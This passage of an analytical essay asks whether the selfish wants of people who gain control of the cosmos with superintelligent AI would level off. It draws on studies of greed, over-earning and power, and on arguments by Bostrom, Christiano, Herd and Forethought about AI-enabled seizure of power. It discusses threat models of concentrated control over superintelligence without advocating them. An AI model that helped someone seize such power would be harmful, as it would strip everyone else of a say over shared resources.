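A perpetual trust can also outgrow the family. If it earns 3% a year after costs and pays nothing out, it grows to about 2.4 times its size in 30 years, while a family whose members have two children each doubles. At 2%, the trust grows to about 1.8 times its size, which is slower than the family. A controller's trust could not keep growing by a fixed percentage once it owned all the matter within reach, so a family that kept doubling would eventually have less for each member.

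### Rulers and magnates with hundreds of children

The anthropologist Laura Betzig compared 104 societies in *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986) and found that the more arbitrary power the men at the top had, the more women they kept as wives or concubines. In early empires such as those of China, India and the Incas, rulers' harems could hold hundreds or thousands of women. Betzig concluded that men had used power to produce more children, as evolutionary theory predicts.

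Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, is the best-known example. Record books credit him with 888 children. Dominique Busnot, a French visitor, reported in 1704 that Ismail had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. If he had about as many daughters, he would have had almost 1,200 children. Some researchers doubted that one man could father so many, since women are fertile for only a few days a month.

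In 2014 Elisabeth Oberzaucher and Karl Grammer tested the claim with a computer simulation. They varied their assumptions about fertility and how the emperor chose his partners, and found that he would have needed to have sex about once a day to father 600 sons in 32 years. Between 65 and 110 women would have been enough. The simulation shows that Busnot's number was possible but doesn't confirm it.

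A person can have many children without providing for them. Rulers may have wanted the women, or the prestige of a large harem, more than the descendants. After Moulay Ismail died, his sons fought over the throne for about thirty years. A father who wanted each son to have a secure and happy life would have arranged things differently.

Surrogacy and sperm donation now let rich men have a great many children without a harem. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Xu Bo, the founder of a Chinese video-game company, had told a Los Angeles judge that he hoped to have about twenty American-born children through surrogates so that they could take over his business. His company later said he had a little over 100. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, says he has more than 100 children, most of them through sperm donation. In 2025 he told the French magazine *Le Point*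 that all of them would share his fortune equally, but not for thirty years. If his fortune is about $17 billion, as the press estimates, each would receive roughly $160 million.

These men are unusual, because most rich people today seem to want only a few children and to provide for them lavishly. Bill Gates, Warren Buffett and Mark Zuckerberg have three children each. In 1984 Susan Essock-Vitale found that members of the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans had about three children on average, slightly more than other Americans, though they could have afforded hundreds. For most rich people, then, the wish for children seems to level off at a number that has hardly changed with their wealth.

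If a controller had a thousand children and those children had ordinary families, the calculation would change little. Her line would reach any given size about ten doublings, or 300 years, sooner. But if every descendant also had a thousand children, they would outnumber the stars in about seven generations. The outcome depends much more on whether her heirs also want huge families than on how many children she has herself.

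### Self-interest or partial altruism?

A controller who leaves a galaxy to her grandchildren makes other people better off, unlike one who fills it with statues of herself. She may care about her grandchildren for their own sake and give up a great deal for them. But she chose them because they are hers, and might do nothing for equally needy strangers. Her giving is best described as partial altruism with a self-interested choice of who receives it. If she cares only about the size of the estate or the survival of her name, her motive is not altruistic, although her heirs still benefit.

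The choice of recipients matters less as families merge. In 2004, Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Joseph Chang simulated human ancestry with realistic barriers to migration. They estimated that everyone alive today shares an ancestor who lived about two to four thousand years ago. Their simulations also suggest that anyone who lived about seven thousand years ago and has living descendants is an ancestor of everyone alive today. If such a person had left a fortune to be divided equally among all their descendants, every living person would now have a share.

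A controller's bequest could spread in the same way. In a freely mixing population of eight billion, nearly everyone would be her descendant after little more than a thousand years. A trust that paid every descendant equally would then be close to a universal income, whether or not she had intended that.

Many dynasties have prevented this. Under primogeniture the eldest son inherits most of the estate, so it stays with one heir per generation however large the family grows. The Habsburgs often married relatives, which kept land and titles in the family. Distance would have the same effect on a larger scale, because descendants in galaxies that have lost contact could never have children together.

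Her heirs would also have wants. Unless she tied up the estate in a trust, each heir would control part of it and could spend some of that on monuments, longer lives or other people. A bequest therefore often postpones the decision about how to use the resources and leaves it to people whose desires she cannot know.

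## Are some personal wants resource-hungry by their nature?

For most of the wants examined so far, resources are a means to something else, such as rank, safety, a longer life or a secure family. A few personal wants are for quantity itself. Forethought's galaxy collector has such a want, as does the man who would like ever more shrines to his own image. A controller might also want to rule a domain without borders or keep a region of space empty.

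Whether such a want leaves anything for other people depends on what the controller counts as satisfying it. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) calls a value porous if it covers a large volume of space but needs few resources in each part, which leaves room for other values in the same volume. His example is an AI that wants every region of the universe to contain one easily made object, such as a particular one-megabyte file. The same applies to wanting a shrine in every region, or a deed of ownership to it.

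| What the controller wants | What it uses up | What other people can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Her name on the deeds to every galaxy | Almost nothing | Nearly everything, if she lets them live there |
| One shrine in every galaxy, each using one star | One star in 100 billion | Nearly everything |
| As many shrines as possible | All the matter within reach | Nothing |
| A million galaxies with nobody in them | No matter | Everything outside those galaxies |

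A controller could therefore want to own every galaxy and still leave plenty of room for others. But many owners would not accept ownership on those terms, just as few people would feel that a house was theirs if strangers lived in every room.

### Satiable and insatiable values

Bostrom divides values into those that are resource-satiable and those that are not. He takes the term "resource-satiable" from Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give an example of how cheaply a rich society could nearly fulfil many values. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output would be enough to pay everyone alive $40,000 a year.

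Bostrom's example of an insatiable value is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total happiness. On this view, one more happy mind adds the same value whether 10 or 10 billion already exist. The selfish counterpart is a collector who values her ten-billionth galaxy as much as her tenth.

A gamble like the earlier one over years of life can help distinguish such a collector from other people. Suppose a controller owns a million stars and can bet them all on a coin toss that doubles her holdings if she wins. An agent with linear values is indifferent, because her average result equals what she already has. She accepts if the prize is even slightly more than double. An agent with satiable values refuses, because a second million stars would add almost nothing to her satisfaction, while losing the first million would remove nearly all of it.

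However, someone who refuses does not necessarily have satiable values. The table shows what different controllers would need to accept. It assumes that a loser keeps one star, so that the logarithm can be calculated.

| How satisfaction depends on stars owned (x) | Chance of winning needed to risk doubling | Prize needed at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 50% | 2 million stars |
| Square root of x | 71% | 4 million stars |
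| Logarithm of x | 95% | A trillion stars |
| Bounded: x / (x + 1) | 99.9999% | No prize is enough |

Only the linear collector would accept a coin toss that either slightly more than doubles what they have or leaves them with nothing. The others would accept for a large enough prize, except the controller with bounded satisfaction, who would refuse no matter how many stars were offered.

Bostrom and colleagues think most people would much rather have guaranteed power over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. This suggests that the value of power diminishes quickly, although they rely on their own judgement rather than a survey. The example also combines how many lives a person controls with whether she controls her own, which she would lose if the gamble failed. She might be much more willing to gamble with power over strangers.

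### Collectors and hoarders

Surveys suggest that about a third of British adults collect something. Many of them want a complete set. Forethought describes a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, and once he has them all, there are no more to want. In 1950, the American banker Louis Eliasberg completed a collection of every known United States coin by date and mint.

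Experiments also suggest that people care how items fit together. In 2014 Ellen Evers, Yoel Inbar and Marcel Zeelenberg reported that people sometimes choose a worse item because it makes a better set. To someone who collects this way, a missing piece can be worth more than any they already have, while a duplicate may be worth very little. A controller who wanted one galaxy of each type might stop after a few thousand. If she saw all 20 billion reachable galaxies as a single set, she would want every one and might value the last one most.

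Some collectors choose sets too large to finish. Sir Thomas Phillipps, a nineteenth-century English baronet, wanted a copy of every book in the world. He acquired about 100,000 books and manuscripts and went deeply into debt. His wish was finite in principle, but he spent everything he could on it.

Hoarding is different from collecting. About 2.5% of people have hoarding disorder, which doctors diagnose mainly by difficulty throwing things away, whatever their value. Most of them also acquire too much. A controller with similar feelings might not care about getting another galaxy but find it painful to part with any she had. We can't tell from collectors' sets or hoarders' full houses whether the ten-thousandth item is worth as much to its owner as the tenth.

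### Earning more than one can use

People also accumulate things they know they cannot use or keep. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, studied this in the laboratory. Participants listened to pleasant piano music, which represented leisure, and could press a key to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood, which represented work. "High earners" received a chocolate for every 20 noises, and "low earners" one for every 120. In a second phase, participants could eat their chocolates. They knew from the start that they could not take any leftovers away, so they had no reason to save for later or for anyone else.

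According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), the high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low earners earned 2.5. HuffPost reports that the high earners had predicted they would eat 3.75, so misjudged appetite alone does not explain why they earned so many.

Hsee and colleagues concluded that people keep working until they feel tired, without asking whether they have enough. They call this mindless accumulation. Other results count against a desire for quantity itself as the explanation. People worked about the same amount whichever rate they earned. If they had wanted chocolates in proportion to their number, they should have worked harder when each key press earned six times as much.

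Equal effort at both rates would also make sense if satisfaction rose with the logarithm of chocolates earned, because 10% more work would then add the same satisfaction at either rate. But a second experiment supports the explanation that people were not thinking about how much they wanted. Participants earned jokes, which appeared on a screen during a fixed three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The best number was 6.6 on average. People who started straight away earned 11.3, while people who were first asked a single question about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

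A controller could be more prone to mindless accumulation than the participants were, because machines could collect galaxies for her and she would never get tired. But the same question might stop her, and she could have an adviser ask it. Hsee says his team does not claim that the results apply directly to real life. Listening to noise for five minutes is also a poor model of a career spent building a fortune, which people may enjoy.

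### Greed

*When enough is not enough* (2020) describes a similar experiment with 153 participants, in which greedier people over-earned more. A follow-up survey suggested that the greedier participants disliked the work as much as others did but thought the pursuit of wealth more important. In another experiment, participants over-earned less the second time they took part, but they still earned too much, and the greedier ones still over-earned more.

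These findings make it less likely that advice would cure everyone of wanting more. Seuntjens and colleagues write that greedy people expect more money to make them happier. Someone who expects this might stop if she learned it was false, but a person who thinks the pursuit matters in itself has made no such mistake. *Disentangling greed and self-interest* (Zeelenberg, Evans and colleagues, 2024) found in three surveys that greed and self-interest are distinct traits. People may therefore want more without thinking it would be good for them.

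Psychologists who study greed also use the word "insatiable", but they mean something weaker than Bostrom does. *The good, bad, and ugly of dispositional greed* (Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2022) defines greed as "the insatiable desire for more". People with logarithmic or bounded satisfaction always want more too, so they could score high on a greed questionnaire and still refuse the coin toss. The research provides good evidence that some people never feel they have enough, but almost no evidence that their desires are linear.

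### Would such wants survive reflection?

One objection to worrying about people who want to collect galaxies is that very few people have this desire, those who do have it only weakly, and they would give it up if they thought about it. It is hard to say what a person gains from owning another galaxy she will never visit when she already owns a billion.

The usual reply is that even a faint want can end up with most of the resources if it levels off more slowly than the others. Bostrom and colleagues give an altruistic example, in which a government planner cares mostly about people who want to eat meat and a little about animals. While her society is poor, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. Once it is rich enough, she discourages the practice, almost however little she cares about animals. A slight selfish want, such as a wish to own galaxies, could end up with most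 of the resources in the same way.

The example also shows why it matters whether such wants are rare. A planner who did not care about animals at all would never discourage factory farming, however rich her society became. Similarly, a controller with no wish to own galaxies for their own sake will not start collecting them just because she can. Someone with a faint wish may use nearly as many resources to satisfy it as someone with a strong one, but someone without the wish would use none. The best evidence for the objection would be a finding that most people have no such wish, but nobody has measured this.

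People might also keep the wish after thinking about it. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject the idea of working out what is truly good, expect their views to survive the process, or see their more reflective self as alien and undesirable. It describes people as liking certain things, including their own power, and directly wanting more of them. In the joke experiment, a moment's thought changed participants' behaviour, but they had a clear reason to stop because extra jokes spoiled the ones they had. An extra galaxy would not spoil a collection, so a collector who was asked how many she wanted might sincerely say all of them.

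### When a weak linear want loses

Someone with a weak desire to collect galaxies will spend her extra resources on it only if she has no stronger linear desire, such as filling each galaxy with happy people. Strength here means how much she values the result per unit of resources, so she might think about her collection every day and still keep it small. But the stronger desire could also be selfish. If she would rather use a galaxy's energy to live longer, she will stop collecting, and other people will gain nothing.

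Bostrom points out that one physical structure can often serve two values at once. For example, a collector who cares only about holding the deeds to galaxies can let happy people live in every one she owns.

Even a limited concern for others could lead a collector of galaxies to help them, if their welfare affects how much she enjoys her collection. Bostrom proposes a formula for AI systems in which a bounded value multiplies an unbounded one. With his illustrative weight of 10%, the collector would value her galaxies 10% more if everyone on Earth lived well, so she would give up as much as 9% of them to make that happen, however many she owned. Helping everyone would take far less than that, so she would keep nearly all of them.

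A want can also look linear over a small range and level off later. Suppose a controller's satisfaction from owning x galaxies is x / (x + 1,000,000). The thousandth galaxy adds only 0.2% less satisfaction than the first, so she would notice no difference and might sincerely call her desire linear. Suppose she also values every galaxy she gives away equally, at 1/100 of the value of owning her first. She would keep 9 million galaxies, or 0.045% of the 20 billion within reach, and give away the rest. If her desire to own galaxies were linear over the whole range, she would keep them all.

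People often don't respond to large numbers in proportion to their size. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people value galaxies in the same way, a collector with a few thousand may be about as satisfied as one with a billion.

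But those participants were helping birds, so the study gives just as much reason to doubt that altruism is linear. A controller who gladly gave away her first thousand galaxies might care little about giving away the next billion. People's behaviour at today's scale can't show whether self-interested or altruistic desires would level off more slowly.

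## Would the people who gain control be people whose wants level off?

Surveys measure what most people want, but most people will never control a galaxy. In Bain and Bongiorno's imaginary lottery, a majority in most countries chose a prize of $10 million or less. People who stop once they have enough may never compete for a galaxy. Unlimited wants could therefore be common among the people who gain control, even if they are rare in the population.

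Suppose 1% of people never feel they have enough, and everyone else has a 20% chance of stopping each time their wealth doubles. Everyone starts with $100,000. After 20 doublings, those still going have about $100 billion each, and 47% of them are people who never feel they have enough. After 30 doublings, the figure is 89%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how people who are rare in the population can become common at the top of a long contest.

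Risk could have a similar effect. Only people with linear wants would stake everything they have on a coin toss that would slightly more than double it if they won. If great power goes to people who win a series of such bets, most of them will either have linear wants or have misjudged their chances. The 1,125 German millionaires in a 2022 study were more willing to take risks than the general population, especially those who had made their own money.

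Neither argument shows that controllers would be selfish. A person who wants to fill the universe with happy people never has enough either, and would take the same bets. Some people also gain power without working toward it for long. Forethought expects that leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to seize power with AI, and a general may just hold the right post at the right time.

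### Who gains power and wealth?

To learn whether selfish people rise further, researchers have to measure personality before people gain power, since power might change it. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) did this in *People with disagreeable personalities*, which reports two studies, the first of 457 people and the second of 214. They used personality tests that American students had taken at university or business school, and about 14 years after the tests, they asked the same people how much power they had in their organisations.

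Selfish, combative and manipulative students had gained no more power than others. The correlation between these traits and power, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was about 0.05 in the first study and 0.02 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. For extraversion it was about 0.25. Intimidating their colleagues helped disagreeable people gain power, but being less generous hurt their chances about as much.

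These were mostly ordinary careers, and only about a third of the former students in the first study replied. Anderson says in Medical Xpress (2020) that the results do not directly cover electoral politics, though he thinks politicians need allies too.

Research on more extreme traits also finds weak links. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined studies of psychopathic tendencies and leadership (92 datasets, according to Medical News Today). Men with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, while among women there was almost no relation. In an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, the researchers say that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that organisations are failing to screen out the men who are. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another review of past studies, finds that narcissists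 are no better at leading but are more likely to become leaders, which their extraversion explains.

Greed is closer to the trait that matters here. *Greed* (Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of 2,367 Dutch adults and found that greedier people did better economically but were less satisfied with their lives. According to Psyche's *Greedy people might be frowned upon, but are they the winners?*, greedier people tended to have higher household incomes across the whole sample, but not higher personal incomes. An earlier survey of more than 120,000 Dutch employees found that greedier people worked more often in banking, insurance and real estate, and less often in government.

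Even a weak link between a trait and success in gaining power can matter when only one person in a billion reaches the top. The table assumes that the trait and success both follow a bell curve, and that control goes to the most successful billionth of people.

| Link between the trait and gaining power | Controllers who have as much of the trait as the top 1% of people |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.14 | 7% |
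| 0.25 | 21% |
| 0.5 | About 80% |

Anderson and colleagues' first study is compatible with a link of up to 0.14 for disagreeableness. On these assumptions, very disagreeable people would be up to seven times as common among controllers as in the population, but still a small minority. Nobody has measured the link for wanting resources without limit. If it were as strong as 0.5, most controllers would have that trait to an extreme degree. These estimates assume that traits follow bell curves, which may be inaccurate for people so far from the average.

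### Does selection favour patience?

Selection could continue after a few people or groups have gained control, if some of them gather resources faster than others. In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this process favours patience rather than selfishness. Altruists would not necessarily lose to egoists, because anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, acquire resources and defend them, whether she wants to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of herself.

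Christiano gave two reasons why this has not happened before. Animals act on short-term drives and don't plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution could only favour drives that happened to spread genes. People also cannot pass on their values reliably. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, who gradually pull it back towards ordinary views. If machines let people choose exactly what their successors value, he expected selection to act on the values themselves.

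Patient people would then gain influence. They save more, they may have more children in order to shape the future, and they use political influence for distant aims while others use it for this year's disputes. Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends enough each year that her fortune grows by only 4%. The first person's fortune is a third larger than the second's after 30 years and about 14,000 times as large after 1,000 years.

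Christiano concluded that people's preferences about what happens to themselves, at least on a narrow view of the self, would eventually disappear. He expected most of the remaining preferences to be fairly generous. He observed that when people think about the far future, they care about fairness and rarely want to spend much of civilisation's resources on themselves. He guessed that, by his own standards, a mixture of people's long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse than his, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that he was judging mainly from academics and intellectuals.

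Forethought objects that patient people can be selfish, and that the major decisions may come before they gain much influence. Patient people may also serve a mistaken ideology.

The first objection is especially strong for people who stop ageing. A controller who expects to be alive in the year 3000 has many selfish reasons to care about it, whereas someone who expects to die at 90 has few. She can save as diligently as any altruist and spend everything on herself later. Selection for patience would then favour the people whose selfish wants extend furthest into the future, and those wants are among the least likely to level off.

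The process also needs competitors. A sole ruler who already owns everything cannot fall behind someone more patient, and if several controllers have divided up all the matter within reach, nobody's fortune can keep growing at 5%. A patient controller could still buy distant galaxies from an impatient one, but the buyer could be an altruist or an egoist.

### Does power change people?

In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that power makes people pursue rewards more freely, while a lack of power makes them more cautious. An earlier experiment by Keltner and Geoffrey Ward, which never appeared in a journal, became a popular illustration of this idea. They put students in groups of three, randomly made one the leader, and later brought in a plate of five biscuits. The leaders were more likely than the others to take a second one.

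In a 2003 study, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. Those who wrote about having power were more likely to move or switch off an annoying fan in the room. This suggests that power made them readier to act on what they already wanted, which isn't the same as becoming more selfish.

In a 2006 paper, Galinsky's team asked people to remember a time when they had power or lacked it, then draw a capital E on their own foreheads. A third of those who remembered having power drew the E so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of those who remembered lacking it. In 2016, Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated a different experiment from the same paper at about twenty universities and found almost no effect. Their result weakens the case for the well-known theory that power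 makes people ignore others' perspectives.

Other experiments suggest that power brings out differences between people. In 2001 Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh seated some students in a professor's chair, to make them feel powerful, and asked them to divide a set of tasks with another student. Students who tended to keep track of what others owed them left more of the work to the other person, while students who usually attended to others' needs took more of it themselves.

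A 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, which used real money, is less encouraging. Participants acted as leaders who decided how much they and their followers earned, and they could raise their own pay by reducing the group's total. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and more freedom to choose. In a second experiment, with 240 participants, honest people behaved better than others at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

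Outside the laboratory, researchers can use close elections to separate the effect of power from the kind of person who seeks it, because candidates who barely win should be much like those who barely lose. In a 2016 study, Zambian politicians from both groups played games that measured how far they returned favours. Holding office made them return favours more. Returning favours may be honourable or corrupt, so the study shows that office can change behaviour, but not that it improves behaviour.

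Anderson and colleagues also measured personality again after participants had gained whatever power they would. Those with more power were still no more disagreeable than the others. If ordinary office power made people much more selfish, the second measurement should have shown some sign of it, although people may not describe their own selfishness accurately.

None of these studies measured whether power changes the point at which wants level off. Most gave people a feeling of power that lasted for minutes. The studies suggest that a controller's existing character would matter, but they can't show how a thousand years in charge would affect it.

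### Would secure power improve a controller's character?

Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that the wants of the people who gain control would level off. He accepts that powerful people are probably somewhat worse than average and that competing for power makes them worse. But he thinks most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. In his view, rulers have done most of their harm out of greed, fear or ignorance, and a ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be free of all three. He thinks she would refine her values over centuries, with honest advice and criticism.

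Herd puts the chance of good or very good results at 90–99% if one powerful person gains control of superintelligence and keeps it. He calls a future "good" if the people living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would approve of it. He gives the people most likely to gain that control a 1–10% chance of being truly horrible rulers. He stresses that he is very uncertain.

That forecast could come true even if the ruler's selfish desires never levelled off. Herd expects most people who reflect long enough to favour freedom and well-being for everyone, while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects. He grants that leaving only part of the cosmos for shared purposes might be a moral tragedy compared with the best possible outcome, though far better than failure.

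His argument also depends on the ruler wanting honest advice. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter her only if she asked it to, and that she would remember having asked. But he concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to collect flatterers, and that people avoid those who raise painful questions. Even honest advice may not be enough. Forethought points out that a self-interested person could use it to get more of what she wants. A short explanation also may not persuade her of something she would accept only after millions of years of thought. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

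Long reflection helps only if the ruler does it. One commenter on Herd's debate with cousin_it argued that comfort makes people complacent, and that they often start the hard work of improving themselves only when distractions stop working. A superintelligence could supply better distractions forever. The commenter also objected that a ruler might first change herself in some other way and lose all interest in moral growth.

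Suppose that each century she has a 2% chance of starting on the path Herd hopes for, and a 1% chance of making a change that permanently rules it out. Her chance of ever starting is then about two thirds, however long she lives. Extra time helps only if she is much more likely to start on the path than to rule it out.

Having no rivals would remove some reasons for hoarding, such as paying for defense, which Herd expects people to do less. It would not remove a wish to live longer or to own galaxies for their own sake. Reflection might make that wish more consistent without weakening it. Herd says secure reflection "purifies" people in the sense of making their values more coherent, which is good only if those values are good on balance.

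### Leopold's two kingdoms

In his debate with Herd, cousin_it answers with the example of Leopold II, who was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State. Leopold treated Belgians well, but in the Congo his agents forced people to collect rubber through hostage-taking, mutilation and murder. Since he ruled both at the same time, his character cannot explain the difference in treatment, but his power can, because Belgians had a parliament and a constitution to restrain him.

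Leopold is also a poor example of a man whose wants levelled off. He was already very rich, and he spent much of the rubber money on palaces, monuments and property in Belgium and on the French Riviera.

Herd replies that Leopold abused people to get their resources, which a ruler with superintelligence would not need to do. He adds that if failing to give people equal shares of the galaxies counts as mistreatment, a ruler might still mistreat them in that way. This exception is the main issue for the self-interested share, because a ruler like Leopold could treat everyone kindly and still keep nearly everything.

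cousin_it raises two further problems. A ruler with resources to spare might create new creatures that please him more than existing people do. And rulers want obedience, so they would reject an AI that questioned them before it had a chance to make them wiser.

Another reader summed up Herd's case as "the real dictatorship has never been tried" and argued that people who do great harm for a small profit must care very little about their victims, and that removing the profit would not make them care more. Herd answered that he claims only that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, which he thinks is enough for a good future on average. That may be enough for rulers to treat people kindly, but a ruler with no sadism could still have a linear selfish want.

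### One controller or many?

Having more controllers makes the outcome less extreme, but no less selfish on average. Suppose one in five possible controllers has a linear selfish want and would spend everything on it. With a single controller, the chance that the whole cosmos goes to such a want is 20%. If ten controllers divide the cosmos equally, the expected share is still 20%, but the chance that all ten are like this is only about one in ten million.

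The more people share control, the more likely it also is that at least one of them has an unusual, generous aim. If one person in a hundred wants to use galaxies for the good of others, there is a 1% chance that a sole ruler is such a person. A group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a group of a thousand almost certainly includes several. Such a person could buy galaxies from others in control who care little about owning them. Forethought gives a similar reason to think that concentrated power makes a very good future less likely.

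These figures are calculated as if the people who gain control were drawn independently from the population. But ten people who won the same contest may all share the trait that helped them win, and competing with each other for status could give them wants that a sole ruler wouldn't have. Herd thinks a small group that shared one superintelligence would be safer than a single ruler, because combining its members' wishes would dilute the worst of them. This gives less protection against a want that all the members share.

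### Could early choices fix a person's wants?

A controller could order her AI to serve her present wishes forever, even if she later changed her mind. She could also edit her brain to keep her wants as they are, or sign binding contracts that divide up the galaxies before she has thought much about how to use them. Christiano expected people to resist fixing values they had adopted in haste. Herd also thinks a secure ruler is unlikely to bind herself, because doing so would limit her freedom, but he accepts that some choices may become loosely fixed in the short term.

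If the person who gains control still has modest wants, making those wants permanent early could keep the self-interested share small. But people may be at their most fearful and competitive just after winning a struggle for power, so that is a bad time to make their wants permanent.

A controller may also underestimate how much she would change. In a 2013 study by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, more than 19,000 people either reported how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years or predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than slightly younger people predicted. This supports Herd's view that people change more than they expect. A controller might therefore see little harm in fixing her present wants, because she already thinks of them as final.
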